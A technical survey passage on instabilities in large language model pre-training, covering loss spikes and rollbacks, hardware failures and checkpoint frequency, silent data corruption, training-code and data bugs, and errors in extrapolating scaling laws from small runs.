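| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B (MoE) | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B (MoE), phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B (MoE), phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

Rollbacks often worked well. At step 84,114 of the 375B model's first phase, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back to step 82,001 and reran the same steps without a spike.

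The stretch after step 199,500 was much harder to get through. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times and got through only after a rollback to step 200,000.

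The team deliberately set no limit on such repeats in the monitoring program, because a run that keeps failing at the same step alerts an engineer to a bad checkpoint. Each repeat counts as another discarded spike, so the 184 discarded in the first phase represent far fewer separate problems.

These episodes are consistent with the replays of suspect batches by PaLM's engineers, who found that a spike depends on the state of the model as well as on the data. The episodes also suggest why it matters how far back a team restarts. A checkpoint saved 40 steps before a spike may already contain the fault, whereas a longer replay gives the parameters more time to reach slightly different values. The K2 Team did not test this explanation.

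The deepest rollback of the 375B model discarded 4,217 steps of 33,554,432 tokens each, or about 141.5 billion tokens, which is 0.9% of its pre-training. Those steps took about 2 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of training compute, a tenth of what Hugging Face needed to train SmolLM3. The 7B model's deepest rollback discarded about 441 billion tokens, which took nearly the same amount of compute.

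The spikes that stayed in the final training histories seem to have done little harm. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When the team divided each model's loss by its final level, the four curves nearly coincided, even though the 7B model had 403 of these spikes and the 36B model had 30.

The timing of spikes varied with the learning-rate schedule. The 0.9B model's learning rate fell throughout the run, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The other models kept a constant rate, and their spikes continued until late in the run. K2-V2, the team's previous model, also had a falling rate and early spikes. The K2 Team suspect that the long constant phase is why spikes continued so late, in which case rollbacks would be partly a consequence of that schedule. Mid-training of the 375B model, mostly at a lower rate, needed only three rollbacks.

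### Changing the model halfway

Marin's engineers found that rolling the run back eventually stopped helping. They were training a 32-billion-parameter model with a recipe that had worked at 8 billion. The larger model's loss spiked far more often, but it recovered quickly, and several people they consulted thought this was acceptable. Then, for the first time, the loss stayed higher after a spike than it had been before. In an earlier account, the engineers describe the rise as tiny in absolute terms.

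| Step | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| about 56,400 | Lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| about 72,200 | Capped unusually large parameter updates | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| before 80,000 | Skipped unusually large updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| from 80,000 | Rebuilt the optimiser's state from the last good checkpoint | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
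| from 80,000 | Replaced AdamW with Muon | Promising at first, then the loss kept rising |
| from 80,000 | Added QK-norm | Spikes stopped |

The first three measures were meant to catch bad updates early, because jumps in update size came before jumps in the gradient norm, which came before the loss spikes. The team capped or skipped any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128. Neither measure got a fully clean test, because the engineers accidentally turned the update cap off for several thousand steps before step 80,000, which they think may have made the instability worse.

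Skipping has a mixed record elsewhere. It limits the damage from a bad step but doesn't fix whatever makes another likely. Ling's developers skip an update when the loss spikes and later return its data to the training stream at random. They report that this makes benchmark scores improve more steadily, but that spikes are hard to eliminate completely. Skipping batches failed in the small model in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, where the average output logit soon swung sharply again and more spikes followed.

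QK-norm, which limits how large attention logits can become, did repair it. The engineers kept the trained parameters, inserted the normalisation and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss was worse at first because the attention layers had learned without normalisation. It caught up after 200 to 300 steps, which was about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective and 6.5 billion according to the earlier account. There were no more spikes over the next 80,000 steps. The change preserved 2.7 trillion tokens of training, and the recovery took less than a tenth as many tokens as K2-Horizon's deepest rollback discarded.

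QK-norm is the likely reason for the lasting improvement, although this was only one run and the engineers also restarted the learning-rate warmup when they added QK-norm. A restart alone could have stabilised the run for a while, but they had already tried restarting from the same point with a rebuilt optimiser state, and the spikes came back within a few thousand steps.

Adding QK-norm may not have been the only remedy. Marin's engineers note that Meta apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have been enough. Marin's peak learning rate was 0.0007, nearly five times that of the 32B K2-Horizon model, although Marin also used larger batches, which usually tolerate a higher rate. The engineers had considered QK-norm at the outset but left it out because their 8B model and trial runs at 22B and 70B had gone smoothly.

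### Older routing and clamped activations

DeepSeek's engineers also found rollbacks inadequate. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the two changes they made instead. One targeted the routing, and the other targeted the extreme values that the routing seemed to make worse.

The first change, anticipatory routing, chooses the experts for each token using older parameters, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. At step $t$, the network still computes the experts' outputs with its current parameters, $\theta_t$, which it would normally use for both tasks. A sudden change in the parameters therefore can't immediately send tokens to different experts.

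To avoid keeping two versions of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in memory, the software fetches the batch for step $t$ early, at step $t-\Delta t$, runs it through the network once and stores the routing choices. Training takes about 20% longer while this method is on, so DeepSeek uses it only after a spike. The software rolls training back a short way, trains with the older routing for a while and then returns to normal. The engineers call the overall overhead negligible.

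The second change limits the extreme values directly. Each expert multiplies two intermediate numbers, a linear part $a$ and a gate $g$:

$$a \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(g), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

When $g$ is large, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is almost equal to $g$, so if $a$ and $g$ both reach 1,000, the product $a \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is about a million. DeepSeek clamps $a$ to between −10 and 10 and caps $g$ at 10, which keeps every product between about −100 and 100. The gate $g$ needs no lower limit because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. DeepSeek used this clamp throughout the training of both V4 models and reports that it removed the extreme values without making the models worse.

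The engineers can say where the trouble appeared and which changes were followed by stable training, but not why the changes worked. Their description of the methods doesn't count spikes before and after or include a comparison run with one method left out, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. Removing extreme values makes sense if they cause the spikes. But they could be a symptom of something else, in which case the older routing may account for most of the improvement.

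### Runs that stayed calm

Some very large runs seem to have needed none of these interventions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent models, calls the training of DeepSeek-V3 "remarkably stable". V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using FP8. Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes while pre-training Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with an optimiser it calls MuonClip, which is Muon with an added safeguard against growing attention logits. After each update, the software finds the largest attention logit $S$ that each attention head produced. If $S$ is above a chosen limit $\tau$, the rule shrinks that head's query and key matrices:

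$$W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_k$$

When the largest logit $S$ in an attention head exceeds a limit $\tau$, MuonClip multiplies that head's query and key weight matrices by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$ each. A logit is a product of a query and a key, so this multiplies every logit in the head by $\tau/S$ and brings the largest back to $\tau$. For example, if the limit is 100 and the largest logit is 400, MuonClip halves both matrices. Unlike QK-norm, which rescales every query and key each time the layer runs, MuonClip changes the parameters themselves, and only in heads that exceed the limit.

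Moonshot AI took a preventive approach with Kimi K2, building the safeguard in before the final run. Such reports are still hard to compare with the K2 Team's logs because there is no common definition of a stable run. The K2 Team describes the training of its 3.7B model as stable, although its detector found 225 spikes in the run's final history. A team that looks only for large, lasting jumps could honestly report none in the same run.

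### Known fixes or new problems?

In 2023, *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* described these spikes as a problem peculiar to the largest language models that threatened further scaling. Marin's engineers came to nearly the opposite view, feeling that they had resisted a remedy everyone else already knew to use.

Size alone is a poor guide to which runs will be unstable. The 7B and 32B K2-Horizon models were trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the 7B needed 43 rollbacks and the 32B needed 13. The 36B mixture of experts had the fewest spikes. The 375B model looks less exceptional when instability is measured per token instead of per step, because its batches were larger. It needed 4.1 rollbacks per trillion tokens in the first phase and 1.4 in the second, compared with 2.0 for the 7B. It also lacked the grouped normalisation that the team credit with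 stabilising four of the smaller models, which may have contributed as much as its size to the unstable first phase.

Large models usually differ from their predecessors in more than size. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, but DeepSeek also introduced new attention mechanisms, switched most of the network to the Muon optimizer, changed the router's scoring function and removed a limit on how widely the router could spread tokens across machines. Any of these changes could have contributed to the instability.

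DeepSeek added a new component that lets each layer pass on several parallel streams of numbers, which a matrix mixes at every layer. The company's engineers found that training with unrestricted mixing was often unstable. If the mixing enlarges the numbers by just 5% at each layer, they are about 20 times larger after V4-Pro's 61 layers. In this case the engineers understood the mechanism, so they could solve the problem in the design. They forced the entries of each matrix to be non-negative and its rows and columns to sum to 1, so that mixing can no longer enlarge the overall signal.

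The evidence favours the engineering view for problems that people have already diagnosed. Attention-logit growth is the clearest example. QK-norm stabilised Marin's run, and Moonshot AI controlled the growth with a different method, MuonClip. New designs can still fail in ways that no existing fix covers, and DeepSeek's routing trouble shows that a team may find a fix long before anyone can explain why it works. Scale makes this worse mainly because large experiments are expensive. An engineer can repeat a small unstable run ten times with one change each, but nobody has published such a comparison for a model of V4's size.

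The published record probably makes the remedies look more reliable than they are, because a company that gives up on an unstable run has much less reason to publish its logs. The K2 Team, Marin and DeepSeek all finished their runs and had good models to present.

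## How do hardware faults and software errors spoil a run?

Every remedy described so far depends on the machines carrying out the calculation the engineers wrote. In a run that uses thousands of chips for months, some chips will break, and the software that coordinates them will contain mistakes. An error that lets training continue can waste far more time than a crash, because the engineers may not find it until they test the model.

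### One dead chip stops thousands

Each GPU in a large run computes gradients for its share of the batch, then waits for the combined gradient before starting the next update. If one GPU fails, the whole job may have to restart from a checkpoint.

Meta published a detailed record of such failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It covers 54 days of pre-training for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops for things like firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected:

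| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

GPU problems caused 268 of the 419, or 64%. Meta's paper gives 58.7% for this total and 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but neither figure matches its counts. The shares above come from the counts, which add up to 419, because the printed percentages add up to only about 95%.

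Over the 54 days, the run failed unexpectedly every 3.1 hours on average. Individual GPUs were still quite reliable, each failing about once in almost six years. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes.

That half-hour is only a rough guide, because reported rates differ widely. *TrainMover* (2024), which presents a system for keeping jobs running through interruptions, cites another figure from Meta, a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At Llama 3's rate, such a job would average about 49 hours between failures. *TrainMover* also gives 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which is closer to the average time between all 466 stops than between the 419 unexpected ones.

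Automation handled almost all of Meta's interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes less automated training, on a cluster so new that it had not yet entered regular service. Hardware faults caused the most interruptions, and someone had to resubmit the job by hand after each failure.

Automatic restarts are also routine in *K2-Horizon*, where mid-training of the 375B model restarted 30 times in 57,000 steps. Seven restarts came in the last stage, whose final history contains no loss spikes. This suggests machine or job failures, although the published counts don't separate those from restarts after a spike.

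Some faults slow a run without stopping it. Since every GPU waits for the others, one slow GPU can hold up thousands, and it is hard to find because it still works. Meta's engineers built tools to pick out the communications between GPUs that were most likely to be causing problems. The engineers also saw training speed vary by 1 to 2% over the day because midday heat slowed the GPUs. Training speed is therefore worth watching alongside the loss. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second and treated any lasting deviation as a warning.

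### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys, but saving them takes time too. Suppose that a save holds up training for a time $s$, that failures come every $M$ on average, and that the team saves after every interval $T$. Saving then takes up about $s/T$ of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys $T/2$ of work, which adds a share of $T/2M$. The total loss is

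$$\frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's formula:

$$T = \sqrt{2sM}$$

If a save takes one minute and failures come every 186 minutes, as they did for Llama 3, it is best to save about every 19 minutes. The run then loses about 10% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating lost work.

| Time per save | Failure every 3.1 hours | Failure every 30 minutes |
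|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | save every 19 minutes, lose 10% | save every 8 minutes, lose 26% |
| 10 seconds | save every 8 minutes, lose 4% | save every 3 minutes, lose 10% |

The formula is an approximation that works best when the interval is much shorter than the time between failures. It also leaves out the time needed to restart. A ten-minute restart would take up another 5% of the time if a failure occurred every 3.1 hours, but about a third of the time if one occurred every 30 minutes. So on very large clusters, recovering quickly matters at least as much as choosing the interval well.

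Meta reported that more than 90% of Llama 3's elapsed time went into useful training. Over 54 days, the job stopped every 2.8 hours on average, counting planned stops. If the 90% figure also holds for that period, each stop lost less than 17 minutes of training on average. Shorter start-up and checkpoint times helped reduce the lost time.

Google's figures suggest that efficiency is harder to maintain as runs grow. Its engineers use "goodput" to mean the rate of useful training progress after subtracting time lost to failures and recovery. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. A similar measure was 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale. The two runs also used different generations of chips, so scale may not explain the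 whole difference.

### Wrong answers without an error message

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and training continues with that result. Restarting from a recent checkpoint is little help if the checkpoint already contains the corruption. Error-correcting codes can repair small errors in stored data, but they don't check arithmetic. The usual causes of silent corruption are manufacturing defects and ageing parts, which may cause errors only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

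*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) collects the rates of silent data corruption that companies have published. It disrupted Google's Gemini training about every one to two weeks. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to it, or one every nine days, though that figure can include only the corruption that someone noticed.

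The damage depends heavily on which bit is wrong. In BF16, the number 0.01 has the exponent bits 01111000. Flipping the last mantissa bit changes the number by about 0.6%. Flipping the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by $2^{128}$, to about $3 \times 10^{36}$. Flipping the next exponent bit from 1 to 0 divides it by $2^{64}$, which makes it almost zero. In a long sum, a term that is wrongly close to zero usually does little harm, but one enormous term outweighs all the others.

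Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training small models on a single GPU. In a 60-million-parameter model, they corrupted matrix multiplications in about one step in ten for 1,000 steps. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Some raised the loss, while flips of the higher exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"), a marker for undefined results that spreads through later calculations.

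In stress tests with errors far more frequent than companies report, almost all the damage to the loss came from errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but in some runs it rose to between 100 and $10^{19}$. Capping the norm can't repair such a gradient, because the wrong entry still dominates and the correct ones shrink to almost zero.

### What real faulty machines do

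For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 nodes through a cloud provider. Each node, a server with several accelerators, had failed the provider's tests because of silent corruption. The researchers trained the same model on each faulty node and on a healthy one paired with it. Their software ensured that healthy nodes produced identical results, so any difference had to come from a hardware error.

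Error rates varied widely between nodes. On the worst node, about 3% of the numbers from the forward attention calculation were wrong, while three others made no errors in that test. The errors also came in bursts, separated by long periods when a node computed everything correctly.

When the researchers gave each faulty node the correct parameters before every step, its gradient was off by at most 5.1%. They then let the errors build up during pre-training. The loss on all 15 faulty nodes looked the same as on the healthy one, but their parameters drifted further and further from the healthy node's.

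Drift alone doesn't mean a model is worse, since changing the random seed also changes the parameters. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on question-answering tasks to see whether the errors mattered. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's, and the answers differed no more than they did after a change of random seed.

On a reading task called CosmosQA, the loss spiked on several nodes, but most of these runs recovered. In the one disastrous case, the spike came near the end of the run, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy node. The faulty node produced normal models for other tasks, so a node's error rate doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do.

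In these experiments, a single faulty node did all the computation. In a large run, averaging with gradients from many healthy nodes would dilute small errors, but a NaN or an enormous value would still reach every copy of the model through the average.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that do lasting harm. They corrupted the outputs of different parts of two models, with 124 and 135 million parameters, at 1% of training steps. Errors in the attention values or the feed-forward layers changed the loss sharply, but the effect faded. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at the time, yet among forward-pass errors they left some of the largest differences at the end of training. This is partly because softmax turns even very wrong logits into weights between 0 and 1, so the outputs look ordinary while attention goes to the wrong tokens.

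This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that forward-pass errors hardly affect the loss. But Xia and colleagues compared each final loss with repeated error-free runs, whose losses differed by less than 0.0005, while Altenbernd and colleagues judged theirs against a spread of 0.006 between random seeds. Errors in queries and keys may therefore do lasting but small damage.

### Catching a chip in the act

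Cloud providers test machines before using them. In the system Ma and colleagues describe, the tests include a small training run whose correct results are already known. But these tests need an idle machine, and a large run can occupy its machines for months. Some of the 15 faulty nodes passed at first and began to fail only after they had been used in training.

Closer monitoring can also make the errors rarer. One node produced wrong gradients at every step when Ma and colleagues compared results once per step. When they compared intermediate results throughout each step, the same node rarely made errors, probably because the extra communication left its processors less busy.

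Checking sums takes less computation. If $C = AB$, multiplying the column sums of $A$ by $B$ must give the column sums of $C$, so a mismatch reveals an error in the multiplication. This method did not reliably detect corruption on the real faulty nodes. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults lay outside the units that multiply matrices.

Repeating the calculation is a more dependable way to detect faults. Ma and colleagues propose a spare group of processors that repeats a different group's work at each step and compares the gradients. Google requires its training software to give exactly repeatable results, partly because any difference between two runs then indicates a fault. Comparing parameters across copies of the model is less useful, because a corrupted gradient that enters the average gives every copy the same wrong update, so the copies still agree.

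Repeating every calculation would roughly double the computing, so researchers try to repeat less. Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest step only when the update to the parameters looks suspicious. Xia and colleagues always recompute queries and keys, because errors there are hard to detect later. For other calculations, they check whether a layer enlarges its signal much more on one worker than on the others. They also scale up the gradients by a power of two, so that more of the high exponent bits are already 1 and a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it.

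These measures added 1.65 to 6.76% to running time and kept training close to error-free runs, but the tests used only artificial errors and models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Recomputing on the same chip could also miss a permanent defect, because the chip could produce the same wrong answer twice. Recomputing on a second machine is a stronger check.

### A trillion tokens from the wrong start

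A programming mistake can spoil a training run even when the hardware works correctly. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens because of one such mistake.

The team used tensor parallelism, which splits each large matrix across several GPUs. Before training starts, every GPU fills its part of the matrix with random numbers. A starting value called the seed determines these numbers, so each GPU needs a different seed, but a bug gave them all the same one.

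If a matrix is split in two, the second half then starts as a copy of the first. This is a problem because the units of a network need random differences to learn different things. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output and receive the same gradient, so ordinary updates keep them identical. According to Hugging Face, the bug left half the weights improperly initialised.

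The loss curve fell smoothly because the model was learning, but it couldn't show how low the loss would have gone in a correct run. The engineers became suspicious because benchmark scores were lower than they expected. The new 3-billion-parameter model was scoring about the same as intermediate checkpoints of SmolLM2, an earlier model whose largest version has 1.7 billion parameters, and levelling off at similar points. This may be because a network made of duplicated halves behaves like a narrower one.

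Continuing would probably have given them a model no better than its predecessor for almost twice the training cost, so they started again.

Benchmarks can also miss software errors. During post-training, the team's data-processing code deleted every system message, the instructions for how a model should behave in a conversation. The test scores had not shown the error, and the team discovered it by chatting with intermediate versions of the model.

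### Two data errors in one run

Marin's engineers found two data errors during the cooldown of their 32-billion-parameter run, after QK-norm had stopped the loss spikes. The cooldown is the last stage of training, when engineers lower the learning rate and add better data to the mixture.

One error was a weak shuffle. To avoid storing a random order for a huge dataset, the software calculated the position of each item:

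$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

$N$ is the number of items, and $a$ shares no factor with $N$. With ten items, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. Every item appears once, and the order looks reasonably mixed. With a million items and the same $a$ and $b$, the order begins 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and keeps rising by 3 for more than 300,000 items. If neighbouring items resemble each other, the model trains on long stretches of similar text.

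Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there. The validation loss, measured on held-out text, did not change. Damage to the model should have affected both, so the engineers concluded that the incoming data had changed, although nobody had altered the mixture. They replaced the formula with a Feistel network, which splits the binary digits of each position into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds.

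The other error involved GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A collection of mathematics data included a file of GSM8K test questions. The engineers had updated their software to leave the file out, but the cluster still held an older, cached copy of the collection.

Test questions in the training data usually raise a score, but here the model scored 54.7% on the standard version of the test, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The leaked questions lacked the calculator notes that the standard version inserts into worked solutions. Marin's engineers think the model had learned the leaked format so well that the notes disrupted its answers. With prompts in the leaked format, its results looked much more reasonable.

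The engineers discarded 32,000 steps, or 1.07 trillion tokens, and repeated the cooldown from step 160,000 with the new shuffle and different mathematics data. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1%, still about 7 points below the weakest of the other models, and all validation losses improved. Because the engineers had changed several things, the gain can't be credited to clean test data alone. The first attempt had also done poorly on MATH, a harder set of problems, where they had no reason to suspect leaked questions.

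### What the loss curve misses

Some drops in test scores remain unexplained. At 20,000 steps into mid-training, the K2-Horizon 3.7B model's MMLU-Pro score temporarily fell by about 28 points, with no loss spike. The 375B model's scores on a reasoning test and a programming test also dropped during the last stage of mid-training, again without a noticeable change in the loss, but both recovered by the next checkpoint.

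The models may have lost some ability for a while, or only the habit of answering in the expected format. The test itself may also have gone wrong. Rerunning it on the same checkpoint would show whether the low score was a one-off testing error.

The loss curve is most useful for detecting sudden, large faults. A NaN or a badly corrupted gradient can show up within a step or so. The change in Marin's data also showed up in the curve, although the engineers needed the validation loss to interpret it. A mistake present from the first step causes no jump, and small hardware errors can change the parameters without changing the loss. To find these, teams need something to compare the run with, such as a repeated calculation or scores from an earlier model at the same stage, and they have to arrange most of these comparisons before training starts.

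## Why do choices tested on small models go wrong on large ones?

A large training run can produce a worse model than it should have, even when the hardware and code work correctly, because engineers chose its settings by testing much smaller models. The best learning rate, batch size and data mixture can all change with scale. Engineers measure these changes across a series of small runs and extrapolate the trend, but it may not continue beyond the largest model they tested.

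The gap in scale between test runs and the final run can be very large. In the experiments used to choose the data mixture for *K2-Horizon*, the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and the longest run used 59 billion tokens. The 32B model then trained on 22 trillion tokens, using roughly 8,000 times as much compute as the largest experiment.

The evidence for a setting can also be weak. The K2 Team first planned batches of 67 million tokens for the 375B model, close to what DeepSeek had used for V3. They tested a scaled-down version of that batch on three narrow models and compared it with a batch half as large. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7 to 5.1%. On held-out text, two of the models improved by only 1.1% and 0.4%, and the third got 0.1% worse. Based on these results, the team halved the batch for the 375B model.

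### How a small error grows

A scaling law is a formula that engineers fit to the losses of small runs. The most common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as $N$ and $D$ grow.

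The floor $E$ and the exponents are hard to tell apart, because a high floor with a steep approach can look much like a low floor with a gentle one. Take two simplified laws in which $x$ is compute, measured in multiples of the largest small run:

$$L_a = 1.500 + 1.000\,x^{-0.10} \qquad L_b = 1.707 + 0.793\,x^{-0.12}$$

| Compute ($x$) | Loss with exponent 0.10 | Loss with exponent 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
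| 0.01 | 3.085 | 3.085 |
| 0.1 | 2.759 | 2.752 |
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 100 | 2.131 | 2.163 |

Over the range of the small runs, the two curves never differ by more than 0.007, about as much as a change of random seed can alter a small model's loss. A hundredfold extrapolation widens the gap to 0.032, which is enough to change the compute budget substantially. To reach a loss of 2.163, a team needs 100 units of compute if the exponent is 0.12, but only about 60 if it is 0.10.

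Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this ambiguity in four published sets of small runs, including those for Llama 3. The usual fitting method searches from thousands of initial guesses and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other fits that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated them all to 300 times the largest run's compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

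Some of that spread comes from poor searching, since the usual method's fitting error was 2 to 180% above the lowest possible. But better searching doesn't always remove it. On an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose calculating the range of predictions from all the near-best fits. Their algorithm divides the possible coefficients into boxes and discards each box that cannot contain a good fit. The factors above describe the extremes of that range, and a single fit may land much closer to the truth.

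### How large should the model be?

The best-known disagreement between scaling laws was about how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50, a result that became known as the Chinchilla law.

With 100 times the compute, the best model is 29 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as many tokens under Kaplan's exponent, but 10 times larger and trained on 10 times as many tokens under Hoffmann's. A developer who wrongly relied on Kaplan's would build a model almost three times too large and give it about a third of the data it needed.

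Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which hold a vector for each token in the vocabulary. This hardly matters in a very large model. In the 375B K2-Horizon, the input embeddings and the output layer make up 0.8% of the parameters. But Kaplan and colleagues worked with small models, where the share is much higher.

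A set of models in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows how strongly Kaplan's way of counting parameters distorts the trend. His method counts only 0.33 million of the smallest model's 5.2 million parameters, but 826 million of the largest model's 902 million. The largest model is actually 174 times the size of the smallest, but about 2,500 times its size by Kaplan's count. This makes the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's 2022 study using small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got exponents close to Kaplan's, so they side with Hoffmann's estimate.

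### Carrying a learning rate upwards

A learning rate that suits a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. Each output of a layer is a sum over the layer's $n$ inputs:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

An AdamW step moves each weight $w_i$ by up to about $\eta$, the learning rate. The gradient tends to push the weights in directions that all change the layer's output $y$ the same way, so the changes add up. With $n$ inputs, the total change in $y$ is roughly $\eta n$ times the size of a typical input. If a team doubles the width and keeps the same learning rate, each step changes the layer's output about twice as much.

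In 2022, Yang and colleagues presented the maximal update parametrisation (muP), a set of scaling rules that compensates for this. It makes the learning rate of the inner layers proportional to $1/n$ and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. Engineers can then tune a narrow model and reuse its settings for a wider one. An inner-layer learning rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 would become about 0.0004 at 6,144, the width of the 375B model.

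The K2 Team fitted a simpler rule to small runs, setting the learning rate in proportion to one over the square root of the number of active parameters. At a fixed depth, the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so the rule is close to muP's $1/n$. Starting from the 0.9B model's rate of 0.0008, the rule gives about 0.00015 for the 375B model, and the team used 0.00014.

Such rules work less well when something other than width changes. Longer runs tend to need lower learning rates, and the argument about width doesn't determine how much lower. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models the project trained from a single recipe, which multiplies the learning rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi model, trained on 628 billion tokens, this factor alone cuts the rate to about a fifth.

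The number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model is another complication. The K2 Team trained six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts and found no clear trend in the best learning rate, which ranged from about 0.003 to 0.01. They took this as support for starting from the same rate regardless of the number of experts. But they also varied the batch size and training length between runs, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of adding experts.

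Some teams prefer rules of thumb to muP. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists an earlier test in which the project's engineers judged muP "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". Their approach had limits too, as the loss spikes in their 32B run showed.

### The data mixture that changed places

The K2 Team's choice of training data is a striking case of small and large scale seeming to point in opposite directions. They compared three mixtures of the same sources and averaged each model's scores over 13 benchmarks:

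| Mixture | Web text | Mathematical reasoning | Instruction-style data | Measured score at 1.5B | Predicted score at 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| Maths-heavy | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.6% | between the other two | 56.7 |
| Instruction-heavy | 23.0% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The instruction-heavy mixture led at every checkpoint the team tested at 1.5 billion parameters. They predicted it would come last at 32 billion, so they used a web-heavy mixture.

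To make the prediction, they trained 33 small models on each mixture and measured their losses on several kinds of held-out text. They fitted a scaling law to the losses on each kind and extrapolated it to 20 trillion tokens, about 340 times as many as in the longest small run. They then converted the predicted losses into benchmark scores using a separate formula, fitted to earlier models of up to 7 billion parameters.

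The predicted order may have reversed because a model soon learns most of what instruction-style data offer. These data resemble benchmark questions and help quickly, but web text is more varied and may keep improving the model for longer. The length of training may matter more here than the size of the model, because the order had already reversed at 3.6 billion parameters.

But the reversal is only a prediction, since the K2 Team never trained a 32B model on the instruction-heavy mixture. The predicted lead of 2.3 points is small for such a long extrapolation. The order also changes exactly where the measured scores end and the predicted ones begin, so the prediction method may have caused part of the change. However, an error that affected all three mixtures equally would not change their order, and the web-heavy mixture was ahead on 11 of the 13 benchmarks.

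### Forecasts that came close

The same team's loss curves give a more direct reason to trust extrapolation. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the curves for the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models nearly coincided. This division forces the curves to meet only at the end, so their agreement earlier in training shows that models of quite different sizes improved in much the same way.

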